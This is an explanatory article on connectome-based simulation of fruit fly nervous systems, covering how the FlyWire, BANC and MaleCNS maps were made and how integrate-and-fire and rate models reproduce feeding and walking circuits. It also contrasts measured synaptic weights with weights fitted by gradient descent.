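# Connectome-based neural simulation and how it differs from deep learning

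## What is a connectome, and which ones exist?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and of the synapses through which they signal to each other. In connectome-based neural simulation, researchers give every neuron on such a map a rule for responding to its inputs, then compute the resulting activity. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, starts from a layout that engineers have chosen and from random connection strengths, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. Both use simple units that pass signals along weighted connections, and this similarity has led some researchers to hope that measured wiring could lead to new kinds of AI. Before 2024, nobody had a complete map of the brain wiring of an animal with eyes and legs. There are now three, all of the adult fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*.

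### Neurons and synapses

A neuron typically receives input on a tree of branches, the dendrites, and sends output down another branch, the axon. Inputs raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage climbs past a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that runs along the axon to its ends. Spikes look much alike, so they vary mainly in timing and number. Many cells in the fly's visual system and most neurons in the nematode worm *C. elegans* never spike and instead signal with smooth changes of voltage.

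The axon passes its signal to other neurons at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the axon releases a neurotransmitter, a molecule that crosses a gap about 10 to 20 nanometres wide and acts on the receiving neuron. An excitatory connection moves that neuron towards its firing threshold, and an inhibitory one moves it away. The effect depends on the transmitter and the receptors that bind it. In the fly, acetylcholine usually excites, while GABA and glutamate usually inhibit. Dopamine, serotonin and a few others fit neither label well, because they mostly change how a neuron responds to its other inputs, often over seconds or longer. At electrical synapses, or gap junctions, current flows directly between two cells.

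Biologists sort neurons into cell types by shape, wiring and gene expression. Most types in the fly are found on both sides of the brain. Modellers usually assume that all neurons of a type behave alike, so they don't have to measure every cell.

A circuit is recurrent if its connections form loops, so that a neuron's output can travel back to affect that neuron. Brains have many such loops. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) describes the fly larva's brain as highly recurrent, especially around its learning centre. It also reports that only two thirds of the brain's synapses run from axon to dendrite, as in the textbook picture, while another quarter run from axon to axon.

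### How a connectome is made

MaleCNS, a map of one male fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of a spinal cord), is a good example of how connectomes are made because *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. The team first dissected hundreds of five-day-old males, fixed the tissue chemically and stained it for the electron microscope. They then checked 44 of the specimens by X-ray for hidden flaws and kept the best one.

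The next step is to slice and image the specimen. The thinnest branches of a neuron are less than 200 nanometres across, too fine for an ordinary light microscope to follow through a dense tangle, so connectomics relies on electron microscopes. The team used a heated knife to cut the specimen into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. An ion beam then shaved each slab away 8 nanometres at a time while an electron microscope imaged each newly exposed surface. Seven machines ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels, or three-dimensional pixels.

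*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a different method, used to make BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), a map of a female fly. The team cut 7,010 sections, each 45 nanometres thick, collected them on a tape, and passed an electron beam through each in turn. The images are sharper within a section (4 nanometres) but much coarser from one section to the next.

Software then aligns the images and traces the neurons through them. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, explain the flood-filling network, the technique that Google contributed to MaleCNS. This image-recognition network starts at a single pixel and works outwards, marking every other pixel that belongs to the same object. Nearly every stage of making a connectome after imaging depends on deep learning, although some people hope connectomes will point to an alternative to it.

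The tracing software sometimes fuses two neurons into one (a false merge) or breaks one neuron into pieces (a false split). Human proofreaders correct both mistakes. For MaleCNS, 29 proofreaders worked for three years, or about 44 person-years in total. They attached loose cell bodies to their axons, separated falsely merged neurons, joined fragments into recognisable neurons, and tried to trace every leftover fragment with 100 or more synaptic connections. Neurons of the same type look alike, so one that looked different often contained an error. A program trained on the proofreaders' decisions attached about 200,000 more fragments. Berg and colleagues estimate that this work was equivalent to four person-years, but it raised the completeness of the connections by only about 1.3%. More than 84 million fragments remain unattached, most of them with very few synapses.

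Synapse detection is automatic too. One network finds the sites where a neuron releases transmitter, and another finds the partners facing each site. A fly's release site usually faces several partners, and *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) follows the convention of counting each link from a release site to a partner as one synapse. In MaleCNS, the detectors found 46 million release sites and 312 million partner sites, or nearly seven partners per release site. Measured against synapses that people had marked by hand, the detectors had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81, so about 18% of the links they reported were false and they missed about 19% of the real ones.

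A detected link is useful only if both of its ends lie on neurons that someone has traced, and in MaleCNS just 40.1% of links meet that condition. Sending ends sit mostly on thick branches, and 94% of them belong to a proofread neuron. Receiving ends sit on thin twigs that break off easily during tracing, so only 42% of them do. Winding and colleagues, who had the same problem on a smaller scale, argue that a neuron tends to contact the same partner on several different twigs, so lost twigs mostly weaken known connections and seldom hide a strong one. That is reasonable for their larva, where they linked 75% of synaptic sites to a neuron. But with well over half the links missing, synapse counts in the adult maps look more like a sample than a complete count.

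The last step is to predict each neuron's transmitter. Berg and colleagues trained an image classifier on neurons whose transmitters were already known from laboratory experiments. The classifier scores seven candidate transmitters at each release site, using a surrounding region 640 nanometres across. The team assigns each neuron the transmitter predicted most often across its release sites, then pools the predictions again across each cell type. They label a neuron "unclear" if it has fewer than 50 release sites or if confidence in its prediction is low.

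### The main maps

Connectomics began with the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge reported the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, according to the laboratory's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Even this small map took decades to settle. The first version had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* compares two later versions, which have 2,990 and 6,334 edges. An edge is a directed connection from one neuron to another, however many synapses it contains, though worm researchers often include gap junctions in the count. Updated maps now cover both adult sexes and extend to the muscles, according to Emmons (2024), *Comprehensive analysis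 of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*.

The larval fly brain mapped by Winding and colleagues was ten times larger, and the adult fly brain was nearly fifty times larger than the larval one. Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped an adult female brain, called FlyWire, using images that another laboratory had already released. Hundreds of scientists and citizen volunteers proofread the tracing on a shared online platform. Dorkenwald and colleagues report 54.5 million synapses between the neurons whose tracing was finished, out of roughly 130 million in the whole brain.

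The FlyWire map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the nerve cord, which controls the fly's legs and wings. About 1,300 descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. Earlier maps covered the brain and cord of different animals, so researchers had to match the cut neurons by shape. Two maps published in 2026, BANC and MaleCNS, keep the brain and cord connected. BANC appeared in *Nature* on 8 June, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. An unusual amount of work went into identifying which muscle, gland or sense organ each of its peripheral neurons serves, but it is less complete than MaleCNS, and only 18% of its detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides. MaleCNS appeared in *Cell* on 3 September, in Berg, Beckett and colleagues'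 *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It contains 166,700 neurons in 11,710 cell types, according to MRC LMB.

| Map | What it covers | Neurons | Synapses between mapped neurons | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | Whole nervous system of a worm | 302 | 6,393 chemical, plus 890 gap junctions | 1986, revised since |
| Fly larva | Brain | 3,016 | About 548,000 sites, 75% linked to a neuron | March 2023 |
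| FlyWire | Adult female brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million | October 2024 |
| BANC | Adult female brain and nerve cord | 155,916, some only roughly proofread | 18% of detected synapses | June 2026 |
| MaleCNS | Adult male brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 124.2 million | September 2026 |

The worm's synapse counts come from a revised dataset that *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* summarises. In vertebrates, researchers are mapping the whole larval zebrafish brain and have mapped pieces of mouse cortex, but no complete, fully proofread map of an adult mammal's brain exists.

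Each of the three large fly maps records one animal, so it may not fully represent others. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that cell-type counts and strong connections in FlyWire largely agree with an earlier map of half a brain from a different female. Weak connections are less consistent. In the larva, Winding and colleagues compared the left and right sides of the brain and found that more than 80% of connections with at least five synapses had a match on the other side, as did more than 95% of those with at least ten. Most connections with one or two synapses had no match, and it was unclear whether these were tracing errors or accidents of development.

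### The connectome as a matrix

For a computer, a connectome is a matrix $W$ with one row and one column for every neuron. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ describes the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$:

$$W_{ij} = s_j \, n_{ij}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the synapse count, the number of contacts from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ excites its partners and $-1$ if it inhibits them. The count is used as an estimate of the connection's strength. Some researchers divide it by the total number of synapses that neuron $i$ receives, so each entry becomes a share of the input. The sign depends only on the sending neuron because modellers assume a neuron has the same effect at all its outputs. This is a simplification, since some neurons release more than one transmitter and some receiving cells respond differently to the same transmitter.

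Take three neurons. A excites B through 12 synapses, B inhibits C through 5, and C excites A through 3. With rows and columns in the order A, B, C:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & +3 \\ +12 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of $W$ shows all of B's inputs, and the second column shows all of its outputs. The circuit is recurrent because a signal can go from A to B to C and back to A. Multiplying $W$ by a list of the neurons' current activities adds up the signed input to every neuron in one operation, which is why this form suits simulation.

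MaleCNS gives a matrix of the same kind with 166,700 rows. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, count 25,582,938 edges in it and 124,177,617 synapses. The number of ordered pairs of different neurons is $166{,}700 \times 166{,}699$, or about 27.8 billion, so the share that is connected is

$$\frac{25{,}582{,}938}{27{,}788{,}723{,}300} \approx 0.00092 = 0.092\%.$$

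More than 99.9% of the matrix's entries are zero, which makes it sparse. At four bytes per number, the full table would take about 111 gigabytes, while a list of only the nonzero entries and their positions takes about 0.3 gigabytes. An average neuron sends output to about 153 others and receives input from the same number.

Dividing synapses by edges gives an average of 4.85 synapses per edge, but the distribution behind such averages is lopsided. In the larva, two thirds of edges had only one or two synapses, while the edges with five or more held 55% of all synapses. Many analyses discard weak edges, which makes published totals hard to compare. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives FlyWire 2.7 million edges, about a tenth of the MaleCNS figure, because it leaves out connections below a threshold and the MaleCNS count has no threshold. The cut-off is meant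 to improve accuracy. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* reports that the developers of FlyWire's synapse detector claim about 95% of connections are correct once users drop those with fewer than five synapses.

MaleCNS is sparse but well connected. Cho and colleagues found that 99% of its neurons belong to a single component in which a signal can travel along edges from any neuron to any other. About 30% of edges are matched by an edge in the opposite direction, compared with fewer than one in a thousand if the same number of edges were placed at random. Cho and colleagues used only which neurons connect to which, ignored the signs and synapse counts, and learned every connection strength through training. Other researchers keep the measured counts and signs and do no training.

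That choice leads to the first of three questions about connectomes and AI, which is how simulating a measured nervous system differs from deep learning. In deep learning, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's connection strengths in the direction that most reduces its error. The second question is what biology contributes, and in particular whether a fly's wiring helps a network learn in a way that other, equally sparse wiring would not. The third is whether AI developed from connectomes would be easier to understand than a trained network, and whether that would make it safer.

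## How is a wiring diagram turned into a running simulation?

The matrix $W$ holds synapse counts and signs, which don't change with time. To simulate activity, a modeller also needs an equation for how each neuron's voltage changes over time, and values for the constants in that equation. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) applies one of the simplest equations that produce spikes to all 127,400 neurons in an early version of FlyWire. It gives every neuron the same constants, adjusts only one number and uses no training. Several later simulations of the fly brain reuse its equations and values.

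### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has no branches and no ion channels. It has a voltage that adds up input, leaks back towards rest, and resets after a spike. In Shiu and colleagues' version, neuron $i$ has a voltage $v_i$ and an input variable $g_i$, both in millivolts:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

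The resting voltage $V_{\text{rest}}$ is −52 mV. The equation on the left pulls the voltage towards $V_{\text{rest}} + g_i$, and the membrane time constant $T$, which is 20 ms, sets the speed. If the input stayed constant, the voltage would cover about 63% of the distance in 20 ms. The equation on the right makes the input fade with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 ms. Once the input has gone, the voltage drifts back to rest, which is the "leak" in the model's name.

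When the voltage reaches a threshold of −45 mV, the neuron spikes. Its voltage goes straight back to −52 mV, its input drops to zero, and it cannot respond to anything for a refractory period of 2.2 ms. If neuron $j$ is the one that spiked, the signal arrives 1.8 ms later at every neuron $i$ that it contacts, and changes that neuron's input:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = 0.275 \text{ mV} \times s_j \, n_{ij}$$

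The product $s_j n_{ij}$ is the entry $W_{ij}$ of the connectome matrix, so the simulation's weights are that matrix times one constant. In the three-neuron example from the previous section, a spike from A raises B's input by 3.3 mV (12 synapses), and a spike from B lowers C's input by about 1.4 mV (5 synapses).

The computer advances the simulation in small time steps. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026), which rebuilt the model to study learning, used steps of 0.1 ms. At each step, such a program adds the spikes due to arrive, updates every input and voltage using its equation, finds the neurons that have crossed the threshold, and schedules their spikes to arrive 18 steps later.

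The experimenter starts activity by making selected neurons, such as the taste cells for sugar, fire at random moments at a chosen average rate. Every other neuron stays silent unless its inputs push it to threshold. Shiu and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times to average over the randomness. One simulated second took about five minutes on one processor thread.

All the constants except 0.275 mV came from earlier fly models or electrical recordings, but their values aren't settled. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, also searched the literature for typical values, and they put the resting voltage at −70 mV. With the same threshold of −45 mV, a neuron's voltage had to rise 25 mV before it fired, compared with 7 mV in Shiu and colleagues' model. The difference matters less than it seems, because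 a modeller can compensate for a larger gap by making each synapse stronger. Shiu and colleagues give this as their reason for varying synapse strength but not the voltages.

### How many synapses does it take to fire a neuron?

Suppose $n$ excitatory synapses deliver a spike at the same instant to a neuron at rest. The threshold is 7 mV above rest and each synapse contributes 0.275 mV, but it takes more than $7/0.275$, or about 26, synapses to make the neuron fire. This is because the 0.275 mV is added to the input $g$, not directly to the voltage, and the input has mostly faded by the time the slower voltage catches up with it.

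For the right answer, write $u$ for the height of the voltage above rest. The input starts at $0.275n$ and decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$. Solving the voltage equation with that input gives

$$u(t) = 0.275\,n \cdot \frac{\tau}{T-\tau}\left(e^{-t/T} - e^{-t/\tau}\right) = \frac{0.275\,n}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right)$$

with $t$ in milliseconds. The voltage rises, peaks and falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

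$$t^* = \frac{T\tau}{T-\tau}\ln\frac{T}{\tau} = \frac{20}{3}\ln 4 \approx 9.2 \text{ ms.}$$

At that moment the bracket equals about 0.472, so the peak is $0.275n \times 0.157$, or $0.0433n$ millivolts. The peak reaches 7 mV when $n = 7/0.0433 \approx 161.6$, so the neuron needs 162 synapses to get there.

An average edge in MaleCNS has fewer than five synapses, so about 34 partners would have to fire at the same instant to make a neuron with average connections fire. Fewer synapses are needed when partners fire repeatedly. If a partner fires 100 times a second through $n$ synapses, the input settles around an average of $0.275n \times 100 \times 0.005 = 0.1375n$ millivolts, which reaches the 7 mV threshold at about 51 synapses. Most activity in these simulations therefore depends on sustained firing by several partners, and a single spike rarely spreads far.

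### What would a more realistic neuron need?

A biophysical model represents the machinery that the integrate-and-fire rules skip. Its usual starting point is the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the giant axon of the squid:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - \bar g_{\text{Na}}\, m^3 h\,(V - E_{\text{Na}}) - \bar g_{\text{K}}\, n^4 (V - E_{\text{K}}) - g_{\text{L}}(V - E_{\text{L}})$$

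The three subtracted terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a passive leak. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ (no longer a synapse count) describe how far the channels' gates have opened, and each changes at a rate that depends on the voltage. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage, then the sodium channels shut while potassium flows out and lowers the voltage again. The model doesn't need separate rules for a threshold, a reset or a refractory period, because all three result from how the channels behave.

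A detailed model also divides the neuron into compartments, perhaps hundreds, each with its own voltage and channels, and current flows between neighbours. A synapse at the end of a long branch then has less effect than one near the place where spikes start, and an inhibitory synapse on a branch can block signals from further out. An integrate-and-fire neuron has neither effect, because it doesn't represent where a synapse sits. With the right channels, a neuron in a detailed model can also fire in bursts or signal without spiking.

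Models this detailed require an enormous number of unknown values. Even the squid equation needs a capacitance, three conductances and three reversal voltages, plus several constants for the gates. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what a full mechanical simulation would require, including the concentrations of dozens of kinds of ion channel. Giving each of Shiu and colleagues' neurons 100 compartments with just three conductances apiece would take about 38 million numbers. A connectome can supply the geometry, because electron microscope images show the shape of the branches, but the images don't show which channels are in the membrane. Even if all neurons of a type share the same channels, modellers would need recordings from thousands of types.

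*Connectomes*, a review of the field, argues that integrate-and-fire models can only make predictions about populations of neurons, because they leave out dendrites and differences in excitability. Shiu and colleagues' results are rather better than that, since many of the predictions they checked were about single cell types, some with only one neuron on each side of the brain.

### From sugar to the proboscis

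FlyWire stops at the neck, so Shiu and colleagues chose to study feeding, a behaviour whose pathway from sense organ to motor neuron lies entirely inside the brain. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment, the rostrum, and an experimenter can see whether it moves.

Switching on the simulated sugar cells made MN9 and several other motor neurons of the proboscis fire. When the sugar cells fired at 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons in the brain became active. At 200 spikes a second, 455 did, which is still under 0.4% of the total. When only the sugar cells on one side were switched on, the MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly. This fits earlier experiments in which flies that tasted food with the legs on one side bent the proboscis towards it.

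MN9's firing is weak evidence by itself, because Shiu and colleagues set the model's one free parameter to 0.275 mV so that sugar cells firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum firing rate. That choice effectively fixed how strongly the model responds to sugar, but not which neurons carry the signal.

As a control, they randomly shuffled the connection weights, keeping their overall distribution the same. With the sugar cells at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run with the real weights and in only 1 of 100 shuffled runs. So the constant alone cannot produce the response. But this control is fairly weak, since a full shuffle destroys almost all the structure of the route from the sugar cells to MN9. A stricter control is degree-preserving rewiring, in which every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs and only its partners change. *Sensorimotor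 behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) used that control when running the same equations and constants on BANC. Sugar input still failed to reach MN9 in the rewired network.

To find out which neurons carry the signal, Shiu and colleagues tested the 200 that responded most strongly to sugar. They switched on each neuron alone to see if it could make MN9 fire. They also switched on the sugar cells while silencing that one neuron, and counted it as required if MN9's firing fell to 80% of normal or less at any of eight input rates. Forty-seven neurons could make MN9 fire, and 14 of those were also required. Silencing a neuron usually reduced MN9's firing most when the sugar input was weak, which suggests that the signal from a strong taste can reach MN9 by several routes.

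Laboratory work had already found ten cell types in this circuit, all of which drive MN9 in live flies. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar, but only eight drove MN9. Five of the ten are required for feeding in live flies, and the simulation identified three of them.

### Predictions that went beyond the known circuit

Cases where Shiu and colleagues didn't know the answer beforehand are a better test of the model, because agreement with published biology can make a model look better than it is. One case concerned taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to attraction to low salt. In the simulation, the Ir94e neurons inhibited MN9. The team then used optogenetics, in which researchers breed flies whose chosen neurons carry a light-sensitive channel, so that light switches those neurons on or off. Activating the Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the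 proboscis to weak sugar. In both the simulation and real flies, bitter-sensing neurons could stop the response to strong sugar, but Ir94e neurons could not.

The team also simulated the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. Only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1 in the simulation, though the wiring diagram might suggest that both groups would. Recordings from live flies showed the same result. The reason may be that JO-F also excites three neurons, probably inhibitory, that connect to aBN1. Silencing all three in the simulation let JO-F activate aBN1, but nobody had yet tested this explanation in flies.

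Some of these results depend on the choice of signs. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in the fly, but Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory everywhere. When they treated it as excitatory, the inhibition from bitter and Ir94e neurons disappeared. The synapse strength mattered less. The standard model, which uses 0.275 mV, matched experiments on 91% of the 164 predictions they could check. Agreement was 85% when they lowered the strength by 30% and 88% when they raised it by 30%, after adjusting the sensory input to compensate.

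### What does 95% accuracy mean?

According to a text about Eon Systems, which Shiu has since joined, reposted by Human Progress, the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That figure matches one experiment in the 2024 paper. Shiu and colleagues had a collection of fly strains, each of which let them switch on one cell type in the brain's feeding region with light. They found 106 of these cell types in FlyWire. For each type, they tested ten flies and noted whether any lifted the rostrum. In the simulation, they made the same cell type fire 50 times a second and predicted a lift if MN9 fired at all.

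| | Flies lifted the rostrum | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted a lift** | 10 | 1 |
| **Model predicted no lift** | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But 92 of those types do not lift the rostrum, so predicting "no lift" every time, which requires no connectome, would have been correct for 87%. The model correctly predicted 10 of the 14 types that do lift it, or 71%, and 91 of the 92 that do not.

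The top row of the table is more impressive than the headline figure. Ten of the model's eleven cell types lift the rostrum, whereas eleven picked at random would include one or two. The result depends on how strongly the experimenter stimulates the simulated cells, and at 200 spikes a second the model made five more false predictions of a lift. Because the many easy negatives in this experiment affect the overall agreement, Shiu and colleagues also report the agreement over their remaining predictions, which was 84%.

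The term "motor behaviour" is also broader than what was tested. The experiment tested whether one segment of the proboscis moves when one cell type is active, and did not cover walking, flying or choosing what to do next.

### Why did it miss Phantom and Usnea?

Phantom is a cell type that makes flies extend the proboscis, though it is probably inhibitory. Its main target, Scapula, is probably inhibitory too, and Scapula contacts Roundup, a neuron that strongly drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Scapula normally inhibits Roundup, so Roundup can fire when Phantom silences Scapula. The simulation cannot reproduce this because every neuron starts with a firing rate of zero. Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model will miss any behaviour that begins with the removal of ongoing inhibition.

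One fix is to give every neuron some background activity. Minnick and colleagues tried this on BANC by sending random input to each neuron. With two input spikes a second per neuron, activating one of the neurons that steer a walking fly reduced the drive to the legs on the same side, which roughly agrees with how flies turn. A network without background activity cannot show this reduction. But the same background input also pushed MN9's response to sugar below the threshold for success.

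The simulation got Usnea wrong for a different reason. In flies, activating Usnea triggers proboscis extension and silencing it impairs feeding, but the simulation predicted neither effect. Shiu and colleagues guessed that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules whose signals aren't captured by synapse counts because they can act over long distances and outside synapses. They tested this by reducing the activity of *Amontillado*, a gene needed to make neuropeptides, in Usnea alone. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

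The model also works less well on another wiring map, BANC. Minnick and colleagues tested it on 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known, and set the criteria for success in advance. Seven passed. The sugar pathway was one of them, but MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second when the sugar cells fired 200 times a second, and not at all when they fired 100 times a second. Shiu and colleagues had tuned the model so that sugar cells firing at 100 would bring MN9 close to its maximum rate. They tuned the weight of 0.275 mV to FlyWire's synapse counts, and BANC has far fewer linked synapses per neuron, which probably explains much of the difference.

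The simulations did worse on smell. In live flies, an odour activates 5–10% of Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode odours for learning. In simulation, Minnick and colleagues found 68% active, whichever odour they used, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. To get a realistic response, they had to cut the output of one class of excitatory neurons to 15% of its measured strength. Asis had a similar problem in FlyWire and dealt with it by reversing the sign of 44 neurons and multiplying another set of weights by eight. Both fixes are reasonable guesses, but each adds a tuned parameter to a model whose main attraction was having only one.

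### A three-neuron rhythm for walking

Sugar makes a neuron fire, which is simple to predict, but walking requires a rhythm. Biologists have long known that many animals can produce one without input from the brain, through a circuit called a central pattern generator, but nobody had identified the neurons of such a circuit for walking in any animal. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues propose such a circuit for the fly in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (*Nature*, 28 October 2026). A preprint, *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), describes the method.

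The team simulated 4,604 neurons that control a male fly's front legs: 1,318 descending neurons, 144 leg motor neurons, and the cells of the nerve cord that contact those motor neurons. Some neurons in the cord don't spike, so they gave each neuron a firing rate $r_i$ instead of a voltage and a series of spikes:

$$\tau_i \frac{dr_i}{dt} = \left[\, r_i^{\max} \tanh\!\left(\frac{a_i}{r_i^{\max}}\Big(I_i + b\sum_j W_{ij}\, r_j - \theta_i\Big)\right)\right]_+ - r_i$$

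The sum multiplies each partner's firing rate by the same signed synapse count as before, and $b$ is a constant shared by all neurons. The model adds any outside input $I_i$, subtracts a threshold $\theta_i$ and multiplies by a gain $a_i$. The $\tanh$ function makes the result level off at a maximum rate, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The neuron's firing rate then moves towards the resulting value with time constant $\tau_i$.

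Each neuron has four unmeasured values (gain, threshold, maximum rate and time constant), which makes 18,416 in all. Shiu and colleagues had given every neuron the same values. Pugliese and colleagues drew theirs at random from plausible ranges, ran the simulation many times with new draws, and looked for results that recurred. This is a good way to handle unknown values, because a result that recurs across hundreds of random draws cannot depend on a lucky choice of constants. Other groups fit these values by gradient descent.

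The researchers then gave steady input to 933 excitatory descending neurons, one at a time, and scored the resulting rhythm in the leg motor neurons from 0 (none) to 1 (perfectly regular). Nearly half scored zero, and only 37 scored above 0.5. DNg100, which biologists already knew could make even headless flies walk, was among the highest scorers. The rhythm persisted when the researchers added random noise of up to 10% to every connection weight, and it also appeared in a simulation based on a separate map of a female fly's nerve cord.

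DNg100 contacts more than 1,400 cells in the cord, so the team removed neurons to find out which ones the rhythm depended on. A program silenced one cell at a time at random, choosing quiet cells more often. If the rhythm score stayed above 0.5, the program removed the cell permanently; otherwise it restored the cell. It repeated this until no more cells could be removed. In 636 of 1,024 attempts, the same three neurons remained, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1).

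The rhythm arises from the connections among four neurons. DNg100 fires steadily and excites E1 through 187 synapses. E1 excites E2 through 539 synapses, and E2 excites I1 through 71. I1 then inhibits E1 through 531 synapses and E2 through 172, which silences both. I1 loses its input and stops too, and DNg100, still firing, starts E1 again. None of these neurons can produce a rhythm alone. In the full simulation, silencing E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over.

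Pugliese and colleagues tested two predictions in live, headless flies, using light to activate descending neurons. In the simulation, stronger input to DNg100 produced a faster rhythm, and in the flies, brighter light produced faster stepping. The second prediction involved DNb08, a cell type whose function nobody had studied. Activating it made the front and middle legs move rhythmically, though the movement looked more like an insect searching for a foothold than walking. The DNb08 result is the more convincing success because there was no earlier result to match.

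The simulated rhythm is also close to a real fly's 7–15 steps a second, but its frequency depends mainly on the range from which the team drew the time constants, which makes the match less impressive. The three-neuron circuit on its own doesn't speed up with stronger input. Even the full simulation doesn't coordinate the left and right legs, and some muscles used in walking stay inactive or lack a rhythm.

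A team led by Salil Bidaye at the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience looked for the same circuit by tracing connections from descending neurons that make headless flies walk or stop. The team identified five neurons, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026). One of the five is in Pugliese and colleagues' three-neuron circuit, and two are in a larger circuit that Pugliese's team found downstream of DNb08. Neither team knows exactly why their results overlap only partly.

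The most direct test would be to silence E1 or E2 in a living fly. If the simulation is right, activating DNg100 should then no longer make the legs step. Nobody has done this yet, because it requires new fly strains in which researchers can control only those cells.

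## How does such a simulation differ from a network trained by gradient descent?

Shiu's and Pugliese's teams took their weights from synapse counts. A deep network has no measured weights, so gradient descent has to find them. A network with only two weights can show how.

### Gradient descent on two weights

The network has an input $x$, a hidden unit $h$ between input and output, and an output $y$:

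$$h = \max(0,\, w_1 x), \qquad y = w_2 h$$

The hidden unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the input is 2, the weights are $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 2$, and the correct output, or target, is $t = 3$.

The forward pass computes the output from the input. Here $h = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and $y = 2 \times 1 = 2$, which is 1 below the target $t$. Training also needs a single number that measures the error, commonly half the squared difference, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, which is 0.5 here.

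The next step is to find how a small change in each weight would alter $L$. The chain rule of calculus says to multiply the effects along the path from the weight to the error:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (y-t)\,h = -1 \times 1 = -1$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (y-t)\; w_2\; f'\; x = -1 \times 2 \times 1 \times 2 = -4$$

The factor $f'$ is the slope of the hidden unit's response and equals 1 for any positive input. Both results are negative, so raising either weight would lower the error, and raising $w_1$ would lower it four times as fast.

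The update moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by its gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, $w_1$ rises to 0.7 and $w_2$ to 2.05. The output is now $2.05 \times 1.4 = 2.87$, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.008. A second update brings the output to 2.99.

Backpropagation does this calculation for networks of any size. It works backwards from the output error one layer at a time, reusing the products already computed for later layers. Computing all the gradients this way takes about as much computation as a few forward passes. An alternative is to change each weight slightly in turn and rerun the network, but this would take more than 25 million forward passes per update for the network that Cho and colleagues trained on the MaleCNS wiring.

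A connectome is full of loops, so training it by gradient descent uses backpropagation through time, which treats every time step as another layer with the same weights. The computer runs the whole sequence, stores the activity at each step, and then works back from the last step to the first. Cho and colleagues' network takes 64 steps to answer an addition problem, so during training it is in effect 64 layers deep.

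### Fitted weights and measured weights

Gradient descent can end at any weights that give a low error. In the two-weight network, every positive pair whose product is 1.5 gives the right answer, such as 0.5 and 3 or 1.5 and 1. The pair that training finds depends on the starting weights. A weight in a pure simulation is a measurement or a guess about an animal, so it can be wrong even if the simulation behaves well.

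When a network in training produces a wrong output, the algorithm changes the weights. Shiu and colleagues left the weights unchanged when their simulation gave a wrong result about Phantom, and looked for a faulty assumption instead.

| | Pure connectome simulation | Ordinary deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the connections | Electron microscopy of an animal | An engineer's design |
| Source of the strengths | Synapse counts times a constant | Gradient descent from a random start |
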